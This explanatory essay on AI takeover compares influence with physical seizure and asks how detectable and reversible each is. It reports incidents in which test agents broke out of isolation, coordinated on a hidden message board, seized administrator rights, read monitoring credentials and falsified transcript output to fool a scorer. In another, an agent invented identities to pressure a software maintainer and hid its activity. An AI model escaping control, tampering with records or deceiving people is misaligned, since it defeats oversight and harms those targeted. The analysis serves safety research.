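# How detectable and how reversible an AI takeover would be: influence compared with physical seizure

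## The two routes to takeover and the questions asked of each

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems, rather than people, control the decisions that shape human societies. Researchers describe two broad ways this could happen. AI systems could seize the machines that modern life runs on, such as computers, networks, weapons and power stations. They could also take control without seizing anything, by influencing the people who give the orders. The two would look very different to someone living through them. This matters because a society can stop a takeover only if someone notices it in time, and can reverse one only if it still has the means and still wants to.

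Loss of control is a wider term than takeover, and writers use it loosely. ASIS, an association of security professionals, gives the usual sense in its summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026: at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control, and regaining control is expensive or even impossible. An example would be an AI agent that keeps running on rented servers after its developer has tried to shut it down. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that definitions like this concern control of the AI system, whereas people ultimately care about outcomes, such as a reliable supply of food. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, because disruption alone may be enough. A takeover is narrower because AI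 systems must also gain the control that people lose.

In a physical takeover, AI systems gain control by seizing or disabling computers, networks, weapons or infrastructure without the consent of those responsible. Hacking counts as physical takeover, for example when an AI system seizes a power grid by getting into the operator's control computers and locking the engineers out.

In an influence-based takeover, AI systems gain effective control over important decisions by shaping what people believe, want or choose, while people stay formally in charge. For example, a parliament could pass whatever its AI adviser drafts because its members have stopped reading the drafts critically, and it would still legally be a parliament.

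Epistemic capture occurs when those who would have to judge whether AI has too much influence base that judgement on sources AI has shaped. For example, a regulator might ask an AI assistant to summarise the public's complaints about AI assistants. The summary may be fair, but the regulator can't tell without reading the complaints.

The two routes affect different parts of what Chin and colleagues think control requires. In their account, a controller must be able to set and change goals. It also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and subordinate parts whose goals agree well enough with its own. Seizing the machines mostly destroys the ability to intervene. The operators know what they want and can see what is happening, but the machines no longer respond to them. Influence acts earlier, on the goals people set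 and on what they think they see.

### Where the ideas come from

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slow AI catastrophe and a sudden one. The slow one, which it calls "going out with a whimper", begins with machine learning being good at reaching goals that people can measure over short periods. A campaign can measure whether Bob votes for Alice, and can search for whatever message makes him do it, but nobody can measure in the same way whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. As optimisation gets stronger, the measurable goals become worse proxies for what people want. In this scenario, police forces make the public feel safer by hiding their own failures, and wealthy investors who try to change the world with their profits end up with advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have.

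The sudden version, "going out with a bang", involves systems that seek influence. Training could produce them by accident, because a system that seeks influence has reason to perform well in training, which makes it hard to distinguish from a well-behaved one. At first such systems are useful and look innocuous. *What failure looks like* gives the example of a system that makes sensible policy recommendations so that it will be consulted more widely. Later, society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together, and the systems no longer have an incentive to behave well. The catastrophe would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Even the sudden version therefore begins with influence, and the essay also allows for a version without any visible catastrophe, in which the systems gain influence legally or by deception.

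Other writers treated persuasion as a danger in its own right. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the days of OpenAI's early language model GPT-3, describes an assistant so reliable on matters its user can check that he starts to trust it on matters he can't. He lets it filter his news and becomes locked in to the product, which is epistemic capture on the scale of a single person. The essay's estimates are now mainly of historical interest. It put a 30% chance on such an assistant becoming feasible at least a year before AI systems capable of long-range strategic planning, but called such figures "very made-up numbers". It also guessed that persuasion was perhaps a tenth as large a threat as the standard scenarios of misaligned AI.

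*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) concludes that an AI system that can act only through conversation gains power over events as its user stops checking its advice. The system's answers determine how quickly the user stops. A check at launch may therefore show that no single answer can do much harm, but later conversations will change how much harm an answer can do.

Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, considered what could happen to a whole society if AI systems held most of its persuasive power. People's beliefs might come to follow whatever the systems have an incentive to promote, or depend on the small group that runs them. They thought this could contribute to a loss of human control, but they also listed reasons why AI might be bad at persuasion, such as its lack of a body and people's distrust of new technology.

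The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two hypotheses about how quickly an AI catastrophe develops. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt large-scale event ends humanity or ruins its prospects. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Her illustration of the accumulative hypothesis is set in 2040, after manipulation, surveillance and mass unemployment have worn down trust for years. Criminals have also been breaking into household devices, and breaches that looked isolated have turned out to form a pattern. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and the distrust that disinformation has already spread impedes the effort to restore order. People lose control in this scenario, but no AI system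 need be in control at the end, so it is only loosely an AI takeover.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, with no triggering event or single seizure of power. The paper argues that these systems serve people tolerably well for two reasons: people steer them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems can't run without human labour and thought. AI could remove the need for human labour and thought, which would also weaken people's ability to steer. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to keep its citizens content, as is already true of some oil states. Politicians could still formally make the decisions while relying on AI systems to tell them what legislation to pass, how to write it, and even what the law currently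 is. Using one system to repair another tends to move the problem elsewhere. If the state makes up for lost wages, for example, households recover their income but become dependent on the state.

In the milder form of this scenario, people stay rich but lose their influence over decisions. In the extreme form, they struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI systems can outbid them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, assume uninterrupted progress in AI and people who never challenge the systems along the way. This is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss resistance and claim that those who resist will lose out to competitors who don't. But this is a prediction about competition, and their whole scenario depends on it. If a few large states could resist together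 without falling behind, much of the argument would fail.

### Route and speed

The route of a takeover, meaning how AI systems gain control, is separate from its speed. In these writings influence is usually slow and seizure is usually fast, but either route can be slow or fast.

| | Abrupt | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | During a banking panic, an AI adviser persuades one minister to sign a decree that gives automated systems authority over payments | Politicians rely on AI advice for more and more legislation, until the advice settles the outcome |
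| Physical | An AI-driven cyberattack takes down the power grids of three continents at once | An AI system gains hidden access to one control network after another over several years, and leaves the access unused |

The literature covers the minister and the hidden access less than the other two cases. For fast influence, the nearest published idea is Burtell and Woodside's warning that systems able to address millions of people directly could change mass opinion quickly, and that political institutions may not be ready. The minister's case requires influencing only one person, who has the authority to sign and is under pressure and short of time. The slow physical case is a dormant intrusion, in which the intruder gets access and then waits. The breached household devices in Kasirzadeh's scenario come close, since each breach looks minor and the danger comes from all of them together.

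The two routes also differ less clearly in speed than a two-column table implies, because both can involve slow preparation and a quick decisive act. A dormant intrusion may take years to prepare and a minute to use. The minister may change his mind in one evening, but perhaps only because the same adviser has been right for the past two years. Someone watching for trouble could in principle detect either the preparation or the act.

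The distinction affects any judgment of which route is worse. Christiano expects his slow catastrophe to have no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, and his sudden one to bring plenty of obvious destruction. That contrast is plausible, but comparing gradual epistemic capture with a sudden attack on the grid changes both the route and the speed. If the capture is harder to notice, the reason may be that persuasion is hard to detect, or simply that slow changes are. A fairer test would compare slow persuasion with the slow intrusion, and the sudden blackout with the minister's sudden decree.

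### Influence with and without a culprit

Some influence would come from an AI system that shapes people's beliefs to further its own aims. Other influence is drift that nobody intends. Kulveit and colleagues say the loss of human influence they describe needs no deliberate scheme or power grab by AI systems. It is enough for companies, governments and individuals to follow their local incentives. "Takeover" is an awkward word for this, since it suggests a taker, but the result could be the same, with people formally in charge of decisions that AI systems effectively make.

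*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests how drift might spread from individual users to a whole economy. Before people compete with autonomous AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams outperform people working alone but their output departs from human values, a growing share of important work will no longer reflect those values.

Burtell and Woodside define AI persuasion as any process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users, whether or not the change is intended. They had in mind the case of Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google asked in 2022 to check whether its conversational model LaMDA used discriminatory language. While talking to the model, he became convinced that it was sentient. His supervisor dismissed the idea and put him on leave, and he went public. Google certainly had not meant the model to convince him of this,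 and Burtell and Woodside leave open whether the model "intended" anything.

When influence is deliberate, an investigator can look for the system responsible, examine its goals and have it switched off. An investigation of drift can find causes but no culprit. Many cases would fall in between. *Risks from AI persuasion* warns that a company which trains a chatbot on naive customer feedback will tend to get one that tells people what they want to hear and confirms their misconceptions. The chatbot has no plan and the company meant no harm, but others could find the training decision responsible and change it. The culprit may also be human, if the small group that runs a persuasive system uses it on everyone else.

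### When the routes join

Suppose an AI model works alongside the engineers of a cloud computing company. Over several weeks it persuades one of them that a security rule is pointless and delays important work. He then issues a credential that he is technically able but not authorized to issue. The model uses the credential to take over servers and shut other staff out. The first half is influence and the second half is a physical seizure, because those responsible for the servers never agreed to it. Neither half would have worked alone, because the model couldn't break in by itself and the engineer couldn't have handed over the whole company even if he had wanted to.

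The order of the two routes can also vary. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the disinformation does its damage after the blackout, when governments need people to believe them and can't get them to, rather than by helping the attackers get in. An AI system seeking power would have no reason to stick to one route, and anyone guarding only the machines or only the public debate would miss what it did through the other.

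### Four questions

Four questions apply to a takeover by either route and at either speed.

One question about each route is whether anyone would detect it. Detection here means only noticing that something is wrong. Detection is much easier with a fixed baseline, a record of an earlier or unexposed state that does not change as the thing being measured changes. Kulveit and colleagues concede that many of the systems they worry about have no such external reference point.

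The question of attribution is whether anyone can establish the cause. This depends on the forensic trail, meaning the records and physical traces that investigators can later use to work out what happened. People can detect a problem without being able to identify its cause. In the slow half of *What failure looks like*, much of the public vaguely senses that something has gone wrong and pushes for reform, but the reforms are badly aimed.

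One question is whether an alarm would lead to action. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event that reveals a danger while there is still time to prevent a catastrophe. It helps only if people respond, and their response may still fail. Christiano imagines military leaders who give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. They notice at once and react strongly, but they have to act through the same automated institutions, so their response may fail for the same reason.

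Reversibility is whether people can regain control, how long that would take and what they would have to give up. It depends on whether they have the means, knowledge and will to do it. After the point of no return they can't regain control, whether or not they know they have passed it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires that people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic means of restoring it. Both conditions could hold while people were still numerous, prosperous and formally in charge.

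## What traces a seizure of machines and infrastructure leaves

Computers record much of what happens on them, mostly to help with repairs and billing. An AI system that takes over a server will usually leave a forensic trail, even if it tries to hide. The trail's usefulness depends on who holds the records, how long they keep them, and whether the AI system could alter or delete them before investigators saw them.

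### The records and who holds them

| Record | What investigators can learn | Who holds it | What can destroy or spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Which account logged in, when and from where | The system's owner and its cloud provider | Routine deletion; an intruder with administrator rights |
| Network traffic | Which machines exchanged data, and how much | Network operators and cloud providers | Short storage times; relaying through other people's services |
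| Altered files and new accounts | What the intruder changed | The victim | Rebuilding a machine before anyone copies its disk |
| Agents' messages and reasoning | What the agents were trying to do | Whoever runs the model | Resets, falsified entries, or an operator who keeps no records |
| Power use | Whether unexplained computing is going on | The data centre and its electricity supplier | Hard to erase, but ordinary work can mask it |
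| Hardware inventories and delivery papers | Whether chips are missing or went to the wrong place | Manufacturers, shippers and buyers | Forged papers; stock that nobody counts |

Organisations routinely delete old logs, so evidence of an intrusion can disappear without anyone tampering with it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), an annual review of break-ins published by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, describes a backdoor called BRICKSTORM that stayed in place for nearly 400 days. A company that keeps its logs for the standard 90 days would by then have lost the first ten months, including any record of how the intruder got in. The backdoor also runs in memory on network appliances with little storage, so investigators often find few traces on the device either.

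Ransomware groups, which encrypt a victim's data and demand payment, now also delete backups. This makes recovery harder and leaves investigators without a clean copy to compare with the altered files.

Power and hardware records are harder for an intruder to alter because outsiders hold copies. They would be most useful if an AI system were running somewhere nobody had approved, for example on stolen chips. They would probably have helped little in the best-documented case so far, in which the agents worked mainly from machines their developer had assigned to them.

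### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public, drove a smaller part. The agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

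Traces had been building up inside OpenAI for weeks. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, found that the agents were using a shared software store as a message board, and advised that the run could continue. The agents then overloaded the store and knocked it offline. On 5 July, responders discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of the store, so they took it down and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed two days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not then know about the message board or understand its significance.

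According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. People detected that something was wrong three times, but treated it as a local fault.

The clean-up of early July could also have destroyed evidence. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI deleted the agents' messages at this point. OpenAI said in its August report that responders preserved the storage. Both could be true if responders copied the disk before wiping the live system.

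Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses a language model to find related security alerts. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company reported that an autonomous AI system had driven the attack from end to end, and that it did not know which model was behind it. It had run AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline and separate real damage from decoy activity, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first did not work because the providers' safety filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines.

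*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a fuller reconstruction that Hugging Face made later, covering about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered the actions from the agent's own logs, which were left on a code sandbox the agent had used. These logs gave Hugging Face its most detailed record of the attack, but few defenders can count on an intruder being so careless.

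#### How OpenAI found out

Nobody at OpenAI connected the disclosure with its own agents. On 17 July (16 July in Willison's timeline), the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity in OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym but still saw no link to Hugging Face.

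The link emerged from a routine request. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own response to the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI (2026) made its role public the next day. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who say OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it.

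#### What the August reports recovered

The reports of 26 August draw on far more material. OpenAI's timeline is precise to the minute. It begins in April, when an agent wrote the first file to the shared store, and ends in July, when responders deleted an administrator account that an agent had created the day before. OpenAI established that agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

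METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for six days in all. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on over 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. The investigators traced messages to the agents that had written and read them, and concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of those had joined the attack.

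The written reasoning changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face, working from records of actions, had inferred that the agent wanted to steal the solutions to its test. METR's investigators found that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. An outsider with only server logs could therefore have established what the agents did and still got the reason wrong. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as set. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. OpenAI's report nevertheless describes the agents as looking for solutions, so even with full access the two accounts of the motive don't quite agree.

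METR estimates that its records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The rest was missing partly because resets had wiped pieces of the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded output. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" is followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small, obvious trials, and according to their reasoning, the agents meant to fool the automatic scorer, not human investigators. METR can't rule out subtler cases, since a good falsification would be designed to be hard to spot.

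OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's 7% figure, unless OpenAI means that the logs accurately recorded a false output. In either case, the log would mislead an investigator.

By 19 July agents had administrator rights over the machines that stored the message board, and they had read the credentials of the sensors for OpenAI's monitoring tool. METR later analysed a copy of the board from 20 July, so agents could have altered the messages before the copy was made. METR thinks this unlikely, but it had no transcripts from those last few days to check.

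OpenAI also set the limits of the outside inquiry. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period formally began on 26 June, but almost everything it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The inquiry excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own network. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed without a note.

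Three people could not read all of the more than one thousand transcripts, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long. Rather than leave most of the evidence unread, they delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR caught these agents making errors, expects that it missed others, and says it can't exclude the possibility that the agents lied.

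A fuller inquiry would also examine how the behaviour arose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced it, which could take weeks or months.

### How long discovery and disclosure took

| Incident | Act | Discovery | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
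| Hugging Face intrusion: the victim | 11–13 July 2026 | By 13 July | 16 July |
| Hugging Face intrusion: OpenAI | 11–13 July 2026 | Alert on 19 July, link established on 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April 2026 | Unknown | 30 July |
| Incident involving Google's Gemini | May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Incident at the US Medicare portal | June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

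According to METR, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, so it had found the intrusion within about two days. It told the public three days later. OpenAI, which owned the agents, took eight days from the first compromise to get an alert that it followed up, and another day to realise what the agents had done. Its staff had seen agents reaching the internet without permission by 26 May, nearly eight weeks before it stopped the tests.

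OpenAI says the system it has since installed to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is OpenAI's own judgement of its tool, made in hindsight, and checking it was outside METR's remit. The claim is believable, though, because the agents wrote down what they were doing in plain words and nobody was reading it.

The Anthropic row comes from a July 2026 Anadolu Agency report that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The disclosure came at least three months after the earliest of these evaluations. Without a discovery date, we cannot tell how much of that time passed before Anthropic knew and how much passed between discovery and disclosure. For Gemini and Medicare, a month alone is not enough to measure any delay. The table therefore contains only one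 properly measured case, whose victim was a technology company that already used AI to monitor its own systems.

### Intrusions that stay hidden

The agents in the Hugging Face case were conspicuous, taking thousands of actions over a few days and bringing down a server inside OpenAI. They disguised some of what they did. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description. But staying unnoticed was not the agents' main aim, and the transcript tampering that METR found was meant to fool an automatic scorer. How quickly they were caught is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a system that prioritized hiding would be caught, and human intruders are a better guide to that.

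Security firms measure dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's arrival and detection. In the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases of North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities and so have legitimate access from the start. Mandiant (2026) links the overall rise to intruders who settle in edge devices (equipment at the boundary of a network, such as routers), which usually don't run standard monitoring software.

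Victims were the first to find evidence of the intrusion in 52% of Mandiant's cases, up from 43% in 2024. In the rest, the first sign came from outside the organisation. The medians probably also understate how long intrusions last, because they include only intrusions that somebody has found, and the ones that nobody has found may be the longest.

In February 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI warned in a joint advisory that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they attribute to the Chinese state, had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. Its targets included energy, water, transport and communications systems. The agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis, because its choice of targets made little sense for ordinary spying. The group relied heavily on administrative tools that were already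 on the machines, so its activity looked much like routine maintenance.

Physical seizure is therefore conspicuous when machines stop working or stop obeying their operators. Gaining and keeping access can be very hard to notice, and detection would do the most good at this stage. Five years would also be long enough for many of the gradual scenarios.

Hidden intrusions give defenders something definite to find, such as an account that nobody created or a connection that nobody can explain. Once the agencies knew how Volt Typhoon worked, they could publish instructions for finding it, and a water company could follow them to check its own systems. The results might be incomplete, because logs can be deleted and some devices keep none. But the search is for facts about a machine, so two competent engineers who examine the same disk will mostly agree on what is there.

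### Knowing whom to blame

People can notice an attack without knowing who is behind it. RAND, a US research institute, explored this problem by running an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times. Participants played senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or someone else.

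These responses also conflicted with one another, so a government could not start all of them immediately. For example, it would be hard to retaliate against China while asking for its help in tracking down rogue agents on Chinese servers. The players therefore stressed the need to attribute an attack quickly, and asked for better AI and cyber analysis and a response plan written before any crisis. Many also doubted that the United States could do much about a rogue agent that had already spread so widely.

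An exercise like this can't establish what real officials would do, and the scenario was built to be confusing. It is still believable that the response would depend on attribution, because whatever the details of the game, a blackout caused by an act of war calls for a different response than one caused by a runaway program.

Hugging Face was in a milder version of this position between 16 and 20 July. It knew that an AI system had attacked it, but not whether the system was a commercial model whose safeguards someone had broken or an open-weight model that anyone might have been running. Its evidence already included OpenAI's server name, but this did not settle the question, because an attacker can route traffic through someone else's machine. The agents had done so with other companies' services.

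The answer came from comparing the agents' stored files, which OpenAI had, with Hugging Face's list of stolen credentials. This required both companies to be willing to talk to each other. If the agents had been running on servers rented under a false name, there might have been no second set of records to compare. A developer with more to lose might have found the match and not disclosed it.

Tracing an attack to a company's servers also doesn't show whether anyone there ordered it. If US officials had traced the intrusion to OpenAI on 13 July but had not seen the transcripts, they could reasonably have suspected an OpenAI employee, or a foreign intelligence service that had taken over OpenAI's machines. Only the test instructions and the agents' reasoning, both held by OpenAI, showed that nobody had ordered the attack.

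## What traces persuasion leaves, and what the lack of visible cases shows

The operators of a covert influence campaign have to open accounts, register websites and report to whoever pays them, and each step can leave evidence for investigators. When an AI assistant changes its user's mind, the only trace is a conversation that the user started. The assistant breaks no rule, so nobody has a reason to investigate. Most known cases of AI influence are covert operations, so they are a poor guide to what assistants may be doing.

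### How investigators find covert operations

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or political outcomes by people who hide their identity or intentions. OpenAI bans ChatGPT accounts it catches doing this and publishes reports about them.

The campaign with the widest reach so far appears in a report of 8 October 2026. Russian operators ran a fake think tank in Latin America called the Social Research Center. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, local employees interviewed experts and wrote reports for it, apparently in good faith. The operators also claimed to have posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera,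 a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that at least one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring entry to people who had professed support for Bandera. OpenAI rated the campaign five on a six-level scale of impact, the first campaign it had rated that high.

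OpenAI learned much of this from reports the operators wrote to their superiors. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write these reports, and Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told KIOS that this shortcut helped get them caught. But the reports were not reliable. The operators had also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, and OpenAI could not corroborate everything they claimed.

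The same report covers an Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to small news outlets. About a dozen outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of them under the names of seven invented journalists. In at least one case, a platform's settings showed that the supposed journalist's accounts were based in Iran. The earliest articles date from July 2025, fifteen months before OpenAI published its findings. OpenAI thinks a commercial firm ran the campaign for a client, but couldn't identify the firm.

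Other operators gave themselves away through carelessness. In August 2026, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* quotes OpenAI as saying that AI-generated social media posts led investigators to the institute's website. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reports that 34 of the 36 articles investigators sampled there were copies of real academics' work. The operators had used ChatGPT to remove wording that might mark them as Russian speakers, but not from the whole website. One article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor" coalition, using the Russian word for traffic light.

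The campaign reached few people, but it continued after it was discovered because OpenAI could close the ChatGPT accounts but not the website. The site was still publishing when the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* examined the case.

An AI provider can also match text its model generated with posts published elsewhere. Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign* describes a case from February 2026 in which OpenAI linked an account to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin network on the messaging service Telegram. The account's user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and six X accounts then posted them. A reader on X would have seen what looked like six unrelated people with similar opinions. In Fox News' *China, Iran-based threat actors have found new ways*, Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI,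 said of an earlier Chinese operation that his team could not have connected the operators' tweets with their newspaper articles without seeing how they used AI.

OpenAI therefore has evidence that social media platforms lack, but only about people who use its models. An operator who runs an open-weight model on his own computers leaves no prompts with any provider. The published cases also over-represent operators who describe their own plans to ChatGPT. One China-linked team in the June 2026 report asked ChatGPT to edit internal reports on how to build "real, trustworthy" Facebook personas. The team kept its accounts separate so that Facebook would not notice the coordination, according to CNA's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to help create fake Facebook personas, avoid detection*. OpenAI found that the campaign attracted little or no genuine engagement.

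Platforms usually look for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) predicts that this will become less effective as swarms of AI-controlled accounts pursue a common goal while each keeps its own identity, memory, slang and posting rhythm. The paper proposes constant monitoring for statistically unusual coordination, but calls such patterns "imperfect fingerprints" because genuine grassroots campaigns also come in bursts and attackers could train swarms to imitate those campaigns. This is a forecast, and the operators OpenAI has described were much clumsier. If the forecast is right, platforms will depend even more on AI providers, who may be able to see the prompts behind the accounts.

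### Two tests on people who had not agreed to them

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-generated comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that they used dozens of accounts and checked the comments before posting. Some accounts had invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Linch (2026) puts the AI comments' success at changing minds at the 98th percentile of the forum's users in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*.

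Nobody at Reddit recognised the experiment while it was running. The company's chief legal officer said neither Reddit nor the forum's moderators had known about it beforehand, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers disclosed 34 accounts after the experiment ended. Reddit removed 21 of them as fake, although the order of events is disputed, and the other 13 stayed up until the moderators acted, according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*.

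The case is useful because somebody outside the platform knew roughly how many accounts there were. Investigators usually don't know how many accounts they missed. Reddit caught about 62%, if the researchers disclosed all their accounts. But removing a fake account is easier than recognising a campaign, and no removal led anyone to the university.

An AI agent tried something similar in July 2026 without anyone asking it to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on a hacking exercise in a simulated network. It had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the maintainers, who decide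 which changes the project accepts, and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the code.

The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. AISI found out on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began, when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then read the agent's activity and stopped all the runs within an hour. The alert came from general network monitoring, and AISI had no monitoring for attempts to deceive people.

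In AISI's case, people could also examine the code itself, and recommendations could not change whether it was malicious. A member of the public who suspected it was opened it in an isolated environment to check. The users of r/ChangeMyView had less to examine, because they could check some of a stranger's facts but not whether he had really worked as a trauma counsellor.

### Influence that breaks no rule

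Suppose someone asks an assistant whether rent control works, and the answer leans slightly one way. The user knows the assistant is an AI, and nobody has faked an account or hidden a sponsor. This isn't a covert operation by OpenAI's definition, even if millions of people get the same answer and change their minds.

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six leading models, and found that the models' influence was substantial. To judge which influence was harmful, the researchers used deliberative polls as their standard. In these polls, ordinary citizens discuss a policy at length and organisers record how their opinions change. This is a reasonable choice, but someone who distrusts deliberative polls could look at the same data and disagree about whether any of the influence was harmful.

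A platform can remove an account for being fake, without having to show that it changed anyone's mind. Anyone who wants to act against a biased assistant has the much harder task of showing that it changed what people think, and preferably also that the change was for the worse.

### What a transcript can and cannot prove

A transcript shows what the assistant told the user, but not what the user would have thought without it. Suppose a voter asks an assistant about a new property tax, reads four arguments against it, and votes against it a week later. He may have already planned to vote that way, his neighbour may have persuaded him, or the assistant may have made him less hostile to the tax.

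The assistant's influence on him is the difference between what he did and what he would have done without the conversation, and nobody can observe both. Researchers get around this by randomly assigning many people to either a persuasive conversation or a comparison group. Apart from chance, the groups differ on average only in the conversation, so a large enough difference in their average opinions can be attributed to it. This method measures the average effect but doesn't show which individuals' minds the conversation changed.

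Someone investigating a physical seizure doesn't usually face this problem, because if they find that an intruder changed a password, they don't have to ask whether it would have changed anyway.

AI conversations are easier to trace than human ones because computers usually record them. OpenAI could trace six people's tweets to one prompt, and AISI is now searching the records of its past tests for similar behaviour that it may have missed. With complete logs, an auditor could check whether an assistant began to answer questions about property taxes differently after an update, and on which day. No comparable record exists of conversations in pubs, among newspaper readers or among party canvassers.

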